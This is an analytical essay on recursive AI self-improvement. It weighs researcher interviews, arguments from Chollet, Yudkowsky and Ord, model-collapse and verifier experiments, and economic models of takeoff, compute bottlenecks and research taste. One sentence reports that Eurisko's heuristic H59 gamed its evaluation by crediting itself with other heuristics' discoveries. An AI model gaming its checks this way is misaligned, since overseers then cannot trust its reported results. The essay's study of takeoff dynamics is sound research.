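These two people could largely settle their disagreement by finding out how well AI judges research ideas. A participant who works as a researcher at a large technology company proposed such a test, and would take an intelligence explosion more seriously if models got better at evaluating ideas in research areas they had not been trained on.

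Eleven participants mentioned computing power as a constraint, more than mentioned any other. Some saw it as an engineering problem that companies would solve by building more, while others thought physical limits could prevent explosive growth altogether. Five participants mentioned data, including one who thought it would limit how far self-improvement could go but saw no other definite limit.

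The PhD student who doubted that current language models could have groundbreaking ideas also expected that within one or two years, AI systems would find significantly more efficient ways to do pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a language model. That would be a real contribution to AI research, though not a paradigm-shifting one. The student could reasonably have answered either yes or no to a poll asking whether AI can do AI research.

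Some company researchers had more doubts about how sudden or important automated AI research would be than about whether it was possible. One objected to the idea that self-improvement doesn't exist today and will suddenly start working one day, because it seemed much more gradual. Another warned against setting legal limits too early, because AI might come to automate AI research and it might turn out to be "not that big of a deal".

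Most participants could say what would change their minds or what signs they were watching for. Twenty-two transcripts contain such discussions, and coding ability came up most often, in eight. A Chinese professor suggested that a model should write 10,000 lines of entirely correct code, because a model that could do that could rewrite most of PyTorch, the software many researchers use to build AI models. Other participants wanted to see an AI system train a moderately large model with very little help, or make researchers ten times as productive. These answers suggest that much of the doubt rested on the evidence so far and that new results could change it.

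Field writes that AI had passed some of the milestones by August 2026. One of his examples is a top result on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. But a company researcher was already citing AI's performance in that contest during the interviews, so it is weak evidence that later events have made the doubts outdated. His examples of systems that run their own experiments are more relevant. One such system, from the company Sakana, has produced papers that passed peer review at workshops, where standards are usually lower than at the main conferences.

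### Why company and university researchers differ

Most researchers at frontier companies saw a clear path to automating AI research. The academics were more divided, and several pointed to major obstacles. Researchers who had left those companies also had mixed views. The groups' views overlapped, though. One professor expected AI to search through the many choices in designing and training a model, and saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student.

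Every participant at a frontier company reported regular discussions of recursive self-improvement at work, and one praised the company's leaders for raising the dangers themselves and encouraging staff to think about them. The subject came up less in universities, and one PhD student doubted that most AI researchers think about it at all. If so, many of them may have no settled opinion and would have to form one on the spot when surveyed.

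Other participants thought career worries kept academics quiet. A PhD student warned that academics risk being taken for crackpots for voicing ideas that circulate "quite liberally in Silicon Valley". A company researcher mentioned fears about funding and said company staff discuss such ideas even if they don't believe in AGI.

This testimony is good evidence that some researchers feel such pressure, but it comes from a handful of people who were partly describing their colleagues. It doesn't show that academics secretly believe in an intelligence explosion. Many may doubt it for ordinary reasons, including the field's long history of unmet promises. Academic culture also rewards criticism. One professor said that people who don't criticize an idea seem not to know enough about it. This makes even researchers with no strong view more likely to express doubt publicly, but it can also expose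 weak arguments that people in a more enthusiastic workplace would accept.

The pressure may be easing. Field notes that the machine-learning conference ICLR hosted a workshop on recursive self-improvement in 2026. Company researchers have also become more willing to discuss it in public. He quotes the employees' open letter about pacing AI, whose signers warn that their companies "could be close to automating AI research". The warning is about replacing researchers, so a signer could endorse it without expecting an intelligence explosion.

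The participants offered three explanations for the difference between companies and universities: who joins the companies, what people see there, and what the companies gain from bold claims. Field adds that enormous salaries and research budgets help attract the "deep believers" who leave universities for the companies.

Some company researchers said they had been convinced by what they saw at work. One remembered what the models could do two and four years earlier, and all the arguments that progress would stop, which "just turned out to be false". That would be a good reason to change one's mind, but people tend to remember predictions that failed in a striking way. Steady progress also doesn't prove that progress will accelerate.

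Skeptical participants replied that companies answer to investors and have reason to exaggerate. This objection is stronger against public announcements than against anonymous interviews, where a researcher gains little by impressing anyone. But a researcher could still sincerely repeat beliefs held by colleagues and leaders that were shaped by commercial hopes. Leaders who encourage talk of self-improvement might also make it awkward for staff to dismiss the idea, much as fear of ridicule discourages academics from defending it.

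All three explanations could be partly true, and the interviews can't show which matters most. The best test would be to ask the same people for their views before they join a company and again a few years later. Interviews with the four former company researchers are a poor substitute, since people may leave partly because they disagree with their colleagues.

Academics will have even less chance to see the evidence that company researchers find persuasive if the participants are right about what companies will release. Of the 20 who gave Field a clear answer, only four expected companies to release models capable of AI research as public products. Half expected companies to keep their most capable models to themselves, and the rest expected a mixture, such as selling a weaker version.

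A few participants also compared countries, but only anecdotally. The Chinese professor described raising the idea of an intelligence explosion on Weibo, a Chinese social network, where people didn't think it was possible and thought it was "years ahead". Those are two different beliefs, and the people who replied may not have been AI researchers. The professor also said Chinese AI companies focus on applications and making money. Several participants familiar with Germany or the United Kingdom reported more skepticism there than in Silicon Valley. Field and colleagues call the international comparison speculative, and it may partly reflect the location of the frontier companies, most of which are headquartered in the United States.

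## Arguments that self-improvement is impossible

Hardly any of the researchers in the interview studies said that self-improving AI was impossible, so the arguments here come from other sources. The best known is a 2017 essay by François Chollet, who created the widely used deep learning library Keras. Other arguments are based on theorems about what programs can prove, experiments in which models got worse when trained on their own output, or the weaknesses of language models. The theorems and experiments are sound, but they are far from showing that self-improvement is impossible.

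### Chollet's 2017 essay

The essay became known as "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", though Chollet's website lists it under a milder title, "The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion". Chollet argued against the idea of a "seed AI", a system slightly better than people at solving problems that would design better systems and soon far surpass human intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI who coined the term "seed AI" in 1998, answered him point by point in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

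Chollet mainly argued that intelligence is always specialized. An octopus has the intelligence it needs to be an octopus, and a human brain placed in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. Children who grow up without human company don't develop normal human intelligence. He concluded that improving a mind's "brain" alone can't make it arbitrarily intelligent, just as speeding up a conveyor belt can't make a factory arbitrarily productive. He also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats random guessing when averaged over all possible problems.

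The theorem is true, but it gives equal weight to every possible world, including worlds where the past is no guide to the future. Yudkowsky illustrated how methods differ in generality with Laplace's rule of succession, which predicts the flips of a coin of unknown bias. After M heads and N tails, the rule puts the probability of heads on the next flip at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). That is one half before any flips, and about two thirds after 150 heads and 75 tails. A program that always predicts heads with 73 percent probability will do slightly better than the rule on a coin that lands heads 73 percent of the time, but badly on most others. A person is more general than either, because she would notice if a coin alternated between heads and tails. In a world with patterns, some methods are more general than others, and the theorem does not rule out a machine that is more general than a person.

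Even if Chollet were right about specialization, it would be a weak objection, because a system could specialize in AI research and still improve AI.

Chollet also argued that no individual could build an AI smarter than a human. He said that would take a whole civilization, with its books, computers and mathematics, and that the resulting AI, like a single person, would be unable to design something smarter than itself. As evidence, he pointed out that people with exceptionally high IQs don't solve all the great open problems or take over the world.

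Yudkowsky replied that human brains are all nearly alike, so the gap between an average person and a genius is a poor guide to what a much larger or faster mind could do. He pointed out that humans have walked on the Moon, while even the smartest chimpanzees can't build rockets. He also gave the example of Go, where human players had built up their knowledge over many generations. In 2017 the program AlphaGo Zero far surpassed them after three days of playing against itself.

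AlphaGo Zero is a counterexample to the general rule that one system can never overtake what a civilization has built up, but it is weaker evidence about AI research. The rules of Go determine exactly who has won, and a computer can play millions of games in a few days. A researcher might wait weeks for a training run to finish and still not know what the result means. Ord mentions two small examples from AI research itself, an AI that found better algorithms for training neural networks in 2016 and one that found a more efficient way to multiply matrices in 2022. Both contributed to the tools for building AI, though neither built anything smarter than itself.

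Chollet's last argument was that self-improving systems are already common and don't explode. Science produces computers and the internet, which help scientists do more science, yet he thought scientific progress was roughly linear. In AI Podcast's *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he cited work by Michael Nielsen in which experts rated the significance of major discoveries from the past 100 to 150 years. Significant discoveries came at a roughly constant rate, although the number of scientists and their computing power grew exponentially. Chollet blamed friction. Easy discoveries run out, larger groups are harder to coordinate, and speeding up one part of the system makes another part the bottleneck.

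Yudkowsky offered the world economy as a counterexample, since it has grown exponentially because people keep finding ways around bottlenecks. He broadly agreed that recent scientific progress had been linear but blamed human bureaucracies, without offering much evidence. He also guessed that if AI researchers' brains ran 1,000 times faster, progress might be only 50 times faster, so he too expected friction to cancel much of the speedup.

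Nielsen's result isn't enough to predict what would happen with AI, because discoveries in physics don't directly increase the number of physicists, whom societies had to train and pay. A discovery that halves the cost of running an AI researcher lets a company run twice as many almost immediately. Suppose each advance makes the next one 10 percent harder. If it also adds 20 percent to research capacity, progress speeds up, but if it adds only 5 percent, progress slows down. AI is improving AI in both cases, so even linear progress would be evidence against an explosion but not against self-improvement.

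Chollet himself does not claim that self-improvement is impossible. In the podcast he called it "absolutely a real thing" and said his case against an explosion was an intuition, not a mathematical proof. In *Future of AI*, a chapter he wrote after March 2025 for the textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, he imagines AI systems that assemble programs from a shared library of components and add new components as they work. They would need to solve each problem only once, which would make them "constantly self-improving". He is willing to call such a system AGI but dismisses a "singularitarian robot apocalypse" as "pure fantasy". According to The Decoder, his lab, Ndea, is trying to build AI that improves itself through experience.

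Chollet may still believe in a ceiling on intelligence. Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* quotes and disputes a post in which Chollet compares increasing intelligence to making a ball rounder, where further improvement eventually becomes marginal. Like the ceiling Chalmers considered, this one would block self-improvement from the start only if AI systems were already close to it. The limit in Chollet's post is also on how efficiently a system turns experience into skill, so a system that had reached it could still run faster or in more copies.

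### What the theorems forbid

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. This limits self-improvement, because it means that an AI system can't have a perfect checker, one that determines for every proposed rewrite of the system whether it would answer questions at least as accurately as the current version. If such a checker existed, one could take any program P and propose a rewrite that first runs P and then, once P has stopped, does exactly what the current version does. The rewrite would give the same answers as before, only later, if P stops, and would never answer if P runs forever. The checker could therefore determine whether any program stops, which Turing proved impossible. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved a similar result for every non-trivial question about what a program computes.

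These results rule out a general guarantee that a rewrite is an improvement, but a system can improve without one. It can reject any rewrite it can't judge, stick to simple changes, set a time limit on every run, or try the new version on 1,000 test problems. Good test scores don't guarantee good results on new problems, but the same theorems apply to human programmers, who still improve software all the time.

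Kurt Gödel's work leads to a related limit. A program might be designed to hand control to a successor only after proving that everything the successor can prove is true. If the successor reasons from the same axioms, the program has to prove that its own axioms lead only to true statements, which no consistent system strong enough for arithmetic can do. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in 2013 and called it the Löbian obstacle, after a theorem by Martin Löb. A program with this rule could approve only successors with weaker axioms, so each generation could prove less than the last.

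The Löbian obstacle is a serious problem for anyone who wants proof that a self-improving system will keep its original aims. It also affects the Gödel machine and other designs that rely on proof. A system that accepts a change because it did well in tests avoids the obstacle, but it will sometimes be wrong.

John Lucas's argument that humans outdo any machine also starts from Gödel. For any consistent machine that can do arithmetic, there is a true statement that the machine can't prove but that a person can supposedly see is true. But a person can see this only if she knows that the machine's axioms are consistent, and for a complicated system she normally doesn't. The standard test for such arguments, which Yudkowsky gives in MIRI's reply to Chollet, is to ask why they don't apply to humans as well. People can't prove their own consistency either, and they have improved AI anyway.

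### Training on a model's own output

A language model learns mostly from text that people wrote. One argument is that if it then trains on its own text, it can't learn anything new and its mistakes will pile up. Information theory partly supports this argument. According to the data-processing inequality, processing data can't add information about the data's source.

The best-known experiment on accumulating errors is in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, which Ilia Shumailov and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate new text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. The later models were worse at predicting real text. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with different-colored tails. When the team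 kept a tenth of the original data in each round, the models deteriorated only slightly.

When models are trained on other models' output, rare things disappear from the text first. Suppose a model writes "abbot" once per 1,000 words on average and generates 1,000 words of training text. The chance that "abbot" doesn't appear is 0.999^1000, or about 37 percent. If it doesn't appear, a new model that copied the word frequencies in this text would never write "abbot", and neither would any model trained only on the new model's output. Over many generations, the text would become more and more repetitive.

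Throwing away the old data at every step is a severe test, and AI companies have no reason to do it. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained successive generations of language models, image generators and models of molecules, either replacing the old data each time or adding the new data to it. The models got worse when the team replaced the data but stayed stable when the data accumulated. For a simple linear model, the team also proved that the error grows in proportion to the number of generations if the data is replaced, but never exceeds about 1.64 times the first generation's error if it accumulates.

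To improve rather than just stay stable, however, a system also needs a verifier, meaning a way to tell its good output from its bad output. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), by Yunzhen Feng and colleagues, tested verifiers on a matrix problem and on news summaries. In both tasks, training on unfiltered model output led to collapse, but filtering the output with a verifier prevented it, even when the verifier made mistakes.

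A toy example shows how a checker can let a weak model improve. A model answers 1,000 problems and gets 100 right. The checker accepts all 100 right answers and 5 percent of the wrong ones, or 45, so 69 percent of the accepted answers are right. If the next model trains on these answers and learns to be right as often as they are, it will get 690 of the next 1,000 problems right. The checker accepts all of those and about 16 of the 310 wrong answers, so 98 percent of the third model's training data is right.

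Each round multiplies the odds of a right answer by t/f, where t is the share of right answers the checker accepts and f is the share of wrong answers it accepts. In this example t/f is 20, so the odds go from 1:9 to 20:9 after one round and 400:9 after two. If the checker accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, t/f is 1 and the model never improves.

This doesn't violate the data-processing inequality, because the checker's decisions add information that wasn't in the model's output. Sometimes a checker doesn't need new facts about the world. For example, the factors of 8,633, which are 89 and 97, follow from the number itself, but finding them takes some work, while checking them takes one multiplication. The inequality doesn't measure this kind of work, which makes up much of mathematics and programming.

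The toy example makes generous assumptions. If the first model never gets a problem right, the checker has no right answers to accept. Yang Yue and colleagues found signs of this limit in 2025 when they studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this method, a program checks a model's answers, and training favors the kinds of output that led to correct answers. The trained models did better on a single try, but with enough tries the original models could solve at least as many problems. This suggests the training mostly made existing abilities more reliable.

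Blind spots in the checker are also more dangerous than random errors. If 1 percent of the first model's answers are wrong in a way the checker never catches, they pass every round along with the right answers and eventually make up about 9 percent of the accepted answers. Eurisko's heuristic H59 exploited a similar flaw by adding its own name to other heuristics' discoveries.

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, compares a completely closed self-improvement loop to a microphone that picks up sound from its own loudspeaker until only noise is left. He accepts that verifiable rewards have brought gains in programming and mathematics, but doubts these gains extend to choosing research questions, where a program can't check the answers. He quotes a 2026 technical paper that describes every improvement loop as "a claim that some signal can substitute for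 human judgment". People still supply much of that judgment. Der Spiegel (2026) reports that developers at Anthropic have to check AI-written code line by line, because the AI too often invents something that doesn't work.

Salvaggio is right about closed loops, but automated AI research doesn't have to be a closed loop. A research system can change a training method, train a model with it, and measure how well the model predicts text that people wrote. The measurement is new information, and the system can keep the change if the score improves. Learning much this way may take many expensive experiments, which is a reason to expect slow progress but doesn't prove that progress is impossible. Salvaggio himself says that giving the loop enough variety is "not an impossible task".

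### LeCun's objection to language models

Yann LeCun doesn't claim that machines can't reach or surpass human intelligence, though his criticism of language models is sometimes read that way. He argues that errors accumulate because a language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If every token has an independent chance e of ruining the answer, an answer of n tokens is right with probability (1 − e)^n. With a 1 percent chance of error per token, a 500-token answer would be right less than 1 percent of the time. LeCun thinks AI should instead learn how the world works, from video for example, and plan by predicting the results of its actions.

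The formula is correct, but it assumes that the system can never recover from an error. If the system caught and repaired 99 percent of its errors, the effective error rate would be 0.01 percent per token, and the 500-token answer would be right about 95 percent of the time. Systems that run the code they write and fix what fails can recover this way. How often they succeed depends on how good their checks are, as in the toy example.

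Chollet also doubts current methods. In Deep Learning with Python, he describes a language model as a static database of patterns that fails on sufficiently new problems, and he wants to combine deep learning with an automated search for programs. But he writes that systems capable of some genuine reasoning began to appear in 2024, when developers found ways for models to adapt while working on a problem. An objection to current methods can therefore go out of date within a year or two.

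LeCun, like the AAAI members who doubted scaling, could be right about language models without ruling out self-improvement by other kinds of AI. He also co-wrote *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which questions whether humans are truly general. The paper calls AGI a flawed concept and favors specialized systems that can surpass people. One such system could specialize in AI research.

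### Which arguments would prove impossibility

If Lucas's argument were sound, it would show that machines can't fully replace human researchers, though they could still help. Chollet's claim that no mind can design a greater one would rule out recursive self-improvement by a single system, but AI could still improve as part of a civilization. The results of Turing, Rice and Gödel, the experiments on model collapse and LeCun's objection are compatible with self-improvement, even where they are correct.

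Lucas was a philosopher, and Roger Penrose, who defended a similar argument, came from mathematical physics. Among AI researchers, Chollet now expects self-improvement without an explosion, and LeCun objects to a particular kind of model. The clearest remaining examples of people who think self-improvement is impossible are the three who answered "never" in the Cybernews poll, and perhaps one or both of the interviewees who dismissed the idea. All are anonymous, and nobody has published their reasons in enough detail to show which of these arguments, if any, persuaded them.

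## Arguments that it is possible but too hard to take off

Most researchers who doubt an intelligence explosion accept that AI can improve AI. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) observes that the strongest skeptical arguments concern the speed and scale of the change, not its direction. These arguments depend on whether better AI speeds up research enough to outweigh the increasing difficulty of that research. Economists have a standard model of this question, but some published estimates of its central parameter imply that progress will speed up, while others imply that it will slow down. Only the AI companies have the data that could narrow the range of estimates.

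### Diminishing returns

Let S be software quality, meaning how much useful AI work a company can get out of a fixed amount of computing power, and let R be research effort. The model is

growth rate of S = c · R^λ · S^(−β),

where c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how far extra effort speeds research. If λ = 1, doubling the research effort doubles the pace, and if λ is lower, the extra researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β = 1, the growth rate that a given team can achieve halves every time S doubles.

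Suppose that β = 1 and a company wants S to keep growing by the same percentage every year. Each time S doubles, the company needs 1.8 times as much research effort if λ = 1.2, or 2.7 times as much if λ = 0.7. Now suppose that AI does all the research. When S doubles, the same computers can do twice as much AI research, so R doubles too. That is more than enough in the first case and too little in the second. In general, growth accelerates only if λ/β is greater than 1. (In Ord's equation, dA/dt = k·A^r, the exponent r corresponds to 1 + λ − β, which passes 1 at the same point.)

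The table shows both cases for an assumed first doubling time of 4.5 months, the recent pace of software progress that Chan and colleagues use.

| | λ = 1.2 | λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 0.87 times | 1.23 times |
| Length of the tenth doubling | 1.3 months | 29 months |
| Time for ten doublings (a 1,024-fold gain) | 26 months | 11 years |

With λ = 0.7, the AI does improve itself, but the process slows down. An older essay, *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, makes this point in words. It says the feedback loop can be expected to speed up progress at times but could easily peter out.

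Progress can still be fast for a while before it peters out, because the ratio determines what happens after AI takes over the research and doesn't account for the jump in effort when it does. Suppose λ = 0.7 and automation multiplies research effort by 100 overnight. Progress immediately becomes 25 times faster, then slows with every doubling of S. It takes about 19 months to fall back to its old pace, and by then S has doubled 15 times, which would otherwise have taken nearly six years. To rule out such a burst, a skeptic needs a further argument, such as that the computing power for experiments would run short.

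### Estimates of the ratio

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated λ/β from the history of three subfields of AI research, and Chan and colleagues rely on their results. The central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, which would mean acceleration. But the 90 percent intervals are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so only the third excludes a slowdown.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use a simpler calculation and get a ratio of about 1, almost exactly on the dividing line. The computing power needed to train a model of a given ability has been falling by about two thirds a year, which means algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year. Research effort has also roughly tripled each year, so each percentage increase in effort has produced about the same percentage increase in efficiency.

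Both estimates are probably too high because they come from a period when computing power was growing very quickly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, improves large training runs much more than small ones, so some of the progress that researchers credit to better software would not have happened without more hardware. If computing power stopped growing, the ratio would be lower.

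Other errors could make the estimates too low. Most estimates leave out improvements made after the main stage of training, such as better use of tools. They also treat researchers as interchangeable, though it may be that no number of mediocre researchers can replace a brilliant one. If so, an increase in AI's ability is worth more than the same percentage increase in the number of AI workers. Ho and Whitfill measured effort by counting the people who published papers in each subfield, which could make their estimates too high or too low.

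Chan and colleagues' calculation uses averages of λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. A λ above 1 is surprising because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. Ord notes that economists normally take λ to be at most 1, because researchers get in each other's way. If λ were 1 and the ratio between λ and β stayed the same, progress would take about 23 months to become ten times faster, rather than 17. The conclusion therefore depends much more on that ratio than on λ being above 1.

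Some skeptics argue only that ideas are getting harder to find. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the economist Noah Smith describes work by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that each unit of AI progress has required more resources than the last and saw this as a reason to doubt an explosion. But this finding shows only that β is above zero, which Chan and colleagues also accept. An explosion is impossible in this model only if β is at least as large as λ.

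In Interconnects, Nathan Lambert expects friction as a company adds agents, which would lower λ. He also cites the "complexity brake" proposed by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who thought each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. That would raise β. Lambert doesn't estimate either exponent, so his argument doesn't establish that these effects would prevent takeoff.

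Around January 2018, a specialist in the theory of computation wrote on the blog of CITP, a technology policy center at Princeton University, that designing machines may well show the same diminishing returns as chess. On this view, Good was wrong to say that self-improvement leads "unquestionably" to an intelligence explosion, and people who expect one have to explain why designing machines would be different from chess. The criticism of Good's word is fair, but chess is hard to draw lessons from. Ord points out that chess programs have improved roughly linearly when measured by Elo rating, the usual scale for players' strength. Because Elo is a logarithmic scale, the same progress is exponential when measured by a program's odds of beating a fixed opponent.

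### How short each round can get

With λ = 1.2, the doublings in the model shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into 35 months. Ord thinks a real feedback loop is very unlikely to behave like this. The model treats improvement as continuous, but AI improves in rounds, one successor at a time. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time.

He proves that capability can become infinite by a finite date only if two conditions both hold. Capability must grow without limit over successive rounds, and the rounds must shorten fast enough that their total length is finite. For example, rounds of two years, one year, half a year and so on would all be over within four years. If every round took at least a month, only a finite number could happen before any given date. A system that squared its capability every month would therefore still have finite capability on every date, even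 though it would outgrow any exponential curve.

With λ = 1.2 and a first doubling of 4.5 months, the fourth doubling would take slightly less than three months, which is too short for some training runs. From then on, each newly trained model would have to be more than twice as good as the last, or some gains would have to come from faster changes, such as better software around an existing model. Ord expects these faster changes to stop producing gains soon if the model itself stays the same.

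He considers it quite plausible that growth will speed up as automation shortens each round, then settle into an exponential much steeper than today's once the rounds reach their minimum length. Capability would finally level off, perhaps because of limits in the training data, the hardware or the type of algorithm, and possibly long before it reaches the limits of intelligence itself.

This is a good argument against infinite growth, which hardly anyone in the field expects, but a weak one against an intelligence explosion in Chan and colleagues' sense, because a steep exponential could still fit years of advances into months. Ord also shows that steadily rising growth rates would be poor evidence of a coming singularity. If capability grew by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next, 30 percent the month after, and so on forever, it would never become infinite.

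### The compute bottleneck

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson note in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that much of the skepticism about an explosion is about hardware. New chips and data centers take years to build, while a company can run better software on its existing chips almost immediately, so people who believe in a fast takeoff focus on software. But researchers also need chips to test their ideas for better software.

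How much this matters depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Suppose research effort R depends equally on computing power for experiments, E, and the number of AI researchers, N:

R = (½E^ρ + ½N^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

When σ = 1, the formula becomes the square root of E times N. The table shows how research effort changes as N grows while E stays the same.

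| Growth in number of AI researchers | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 1.98 times | 10 times | 30 times |
| 1,000,000 times | 2 times | 1,000 times | 250,000 times |

If σ = 0.5, research effort can at most double, however many AI researchers the company runs. Since ideas also get harder to find, progress would soon slow. If σ = 2, computing power hardly limits research.

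Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They fitted two versions of such a formula to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, using changes in the price of computing power relative to labor. If companies buy much more computing power per researcher when it becomes relatively cheap, the two are probably good substitutes. Whitfill and Wu later wrote a paper with Cunningham and colleagues in which they describe the findings as inconclusive.

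The main uncertainty is how large an experiment has to be. Suppose a company has enough compute for 100 experiments, each 1 percent the size of its largest training run, and then discovers an algorithm that is twice as efficient. If experiments must still be 1 percent the size of the largest run, the company can still run only 100, because the discovery raises the effective size of the largest run and of the experiments equally. If experiments can stay at their original effective size, it can run 200. In the first case, Chan and colleagues doubt that software alone could produce an explosion.

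Some evidence suggests that large experiments are necessary. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that algorithms for the main stage of training had improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scales. A method whose advantage appears only in large runs is hard to discover in small ones. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which the computing power available for training limits how much better algorithms can help. Once a company reached that limit, even perfect algorithms would bring no further gain until it bought more chips.

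Chan and colleagues also suggest that researchers may have discovered methods that work best at large scale because they looked for them, expecting computing power to keep growing. An automated workforce that was short of chips would have a reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as university groups do today. In some cases, researchers can already predict the results of large training runs from much smaller ones, and Chan and colleagues think more research could improve these predictions. Both replies are plausible, but they depend on discoveries that nobody has made yet.

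Computing power won't stay fixed either. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and better AI brings in revenue that pays for more chips. Epoch AI estimated that experiments and other development work used 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024, leaving 10 percent for final training runs. Moving computing power from final runs would therefore add little to experiments, so a company would have to buy more. Growth in computing power makes a long acceleration possible even if σ is low, but the pace of that acceleration would depend on factories, power stations and investors. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data center projects.

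### Research taste

A different objection is that AI may carry out research well but be bad at choosing what to research. Suppose AI does all the coding and analysis instantly, but people still decide what to try, and those decisions now take a fifth of a project's time. The project can then become at most five times as fast.

The limit is much weaker if a huge amount of automated work can make up for the scarcity of human judgment. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* (World Commerce Review), economists describe a model in which automating only 13 percent of tasks is enough for explosive growth. They say this surprisingly low figure depends on an assumption that rules out bottlenecks in tasks only humans can do, and they think such bottlenecks matter in reality. They also show that automation can overcome the bottlenecks if it spreads to new tasks quickly enough. In the example above,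 if people's share of the project fell from a fifth to a tenth, the maximum speed-up would rise from fivefold to tenfold.

Some of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed thought that judging ideas is harder than producing them. Transformer notes that in mathematics and programming, judging is usually easier. In AI research, a language model can write a thousand proposals in an afternoon, but testing one properly may take weeks.

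Suppose one idea in 1,000 is valuable and a company can test only 100. If it picks them at random, it has about a 10 percent chance of finding even one valuable idea. Now suppose it generates tens of thousands of ideas and an AI judge selects 100 to test, of which one in ten is valuable. The company will find about ten valuable ideas, which would take 100 times as many experiments if it picked at random. To select this well, the judge would have to be about 111 times as likely to accept a valuable idea as a worthless one. Because better judgment reduces the number of experiments needed, it can substitute for computing power. The two objections therefore reinforce each other, since a company needs more experiments if its judgment is poor and better judgment if it has few chips.

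One reply is that AI can learn taste. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) compared the company's models with its researchers at making decisions in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview beat the humans 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for Claude models released in 2025. Chan and colleagues add that AI can sometimes predict better than experts which research ideas will work. An automated research group would also record thousands of decisions and their results, which could serve as training data.

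This evidence counts against the claim that AI can't have taste, but not against every version of the objection. Anthropic did the comparison itself. Choosing a sensible next step is also easier to learn than choosing a new direction for the field, because the next step may succeed or fail within days. It can take years to find out whether a new direction was worthwhile, and there are few past examples to learn from.

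Others think a large number of researchers can make up for mediocre taste. Chan and colleagues estimate that if expert-level AI took as much computing power to run as today's AI, OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, from the widely read 2024 essay series Situational Awareness, describes a hypothetical company with 100,000 times as many researchers as before. It suggests they could speed up algorithmic progress tenfold, from a threefold gain each year to a hundred-thousandfold gain. Each extra researcher would need to contribute surprisingly little, since a tenfold speed-up from 100,000 times the labor requires a λ of only 0.2. But this assumes the researchers can do something useful without a matching increase in experiments. With σ = 0.5, they could at most double the research effort.

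The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI recently went from making mistakes in arithmetic to solving famous problems. In a passage that Noah Smith quotes, he suggests that AI research also has many easy discoveries left for a very persistent system. That may be true of tasks such as making code run faster, where a computer can check the result in minutes. The comparison is less convincing for new ways of training large models, because each attempt is a training run, which costs far more than checking a proof.

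### Cunningham and colleagues' threshold

Cunningham and eight other economists estimate how close the present loop is to sustaining itself. They look for a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress keeps speeding up even though the number of human researchers, the computing power for training and other outside inputs stay the same. This is a weaker condition than an explosion, because the acceleration might be brief, but Chan and colleagues consider it necessary for a software-driven explosion.

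Their condition has three parts, which they multiply together:

1. How much more efficient algorithms become when research effort rises by 1 percent. This is the ratio λ/β, and they set it at 1.
2. How much more capable AI becomes when algorithms get more efficient. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points.
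3. How much research effort rises when AI gains one ECI point. Hardly any direct evidence exists on this.

If λ/β is 1, the loop sustains itself only if doubling the efficiency of algorithms also doubles research effort. That doubling in efficiency adds only 4.5 ECI points, so each point has to raise research effort by about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 made its research about 15 percent more productive.

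The economists estimated the actual gain by comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. Studies at that time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain, which is about 9 percent per point when spread evenly over the 16 points. At that rate, doubling the efficiency of algorithms would increase research effort by 48 percent, about half of what the loop needs.

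The economists think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the true loop weaker still. But the threshold is just as uncertain. If algorithms have been improving tenfold a year, as Ho estimated in 2026 for the whole process of building a model, and research effort has grown only threefold, the threshold falls from 15 percent to about 7, and a 9 percent gain would exceed it. If the correct figure is instead the 2.5-fold improvement that Gundlach and colleagues found at large scale, the threshold rises to about 18 percent. The calculation helps identify what researchers need to measure, but it gives little reason to be confident that the loop is weak.

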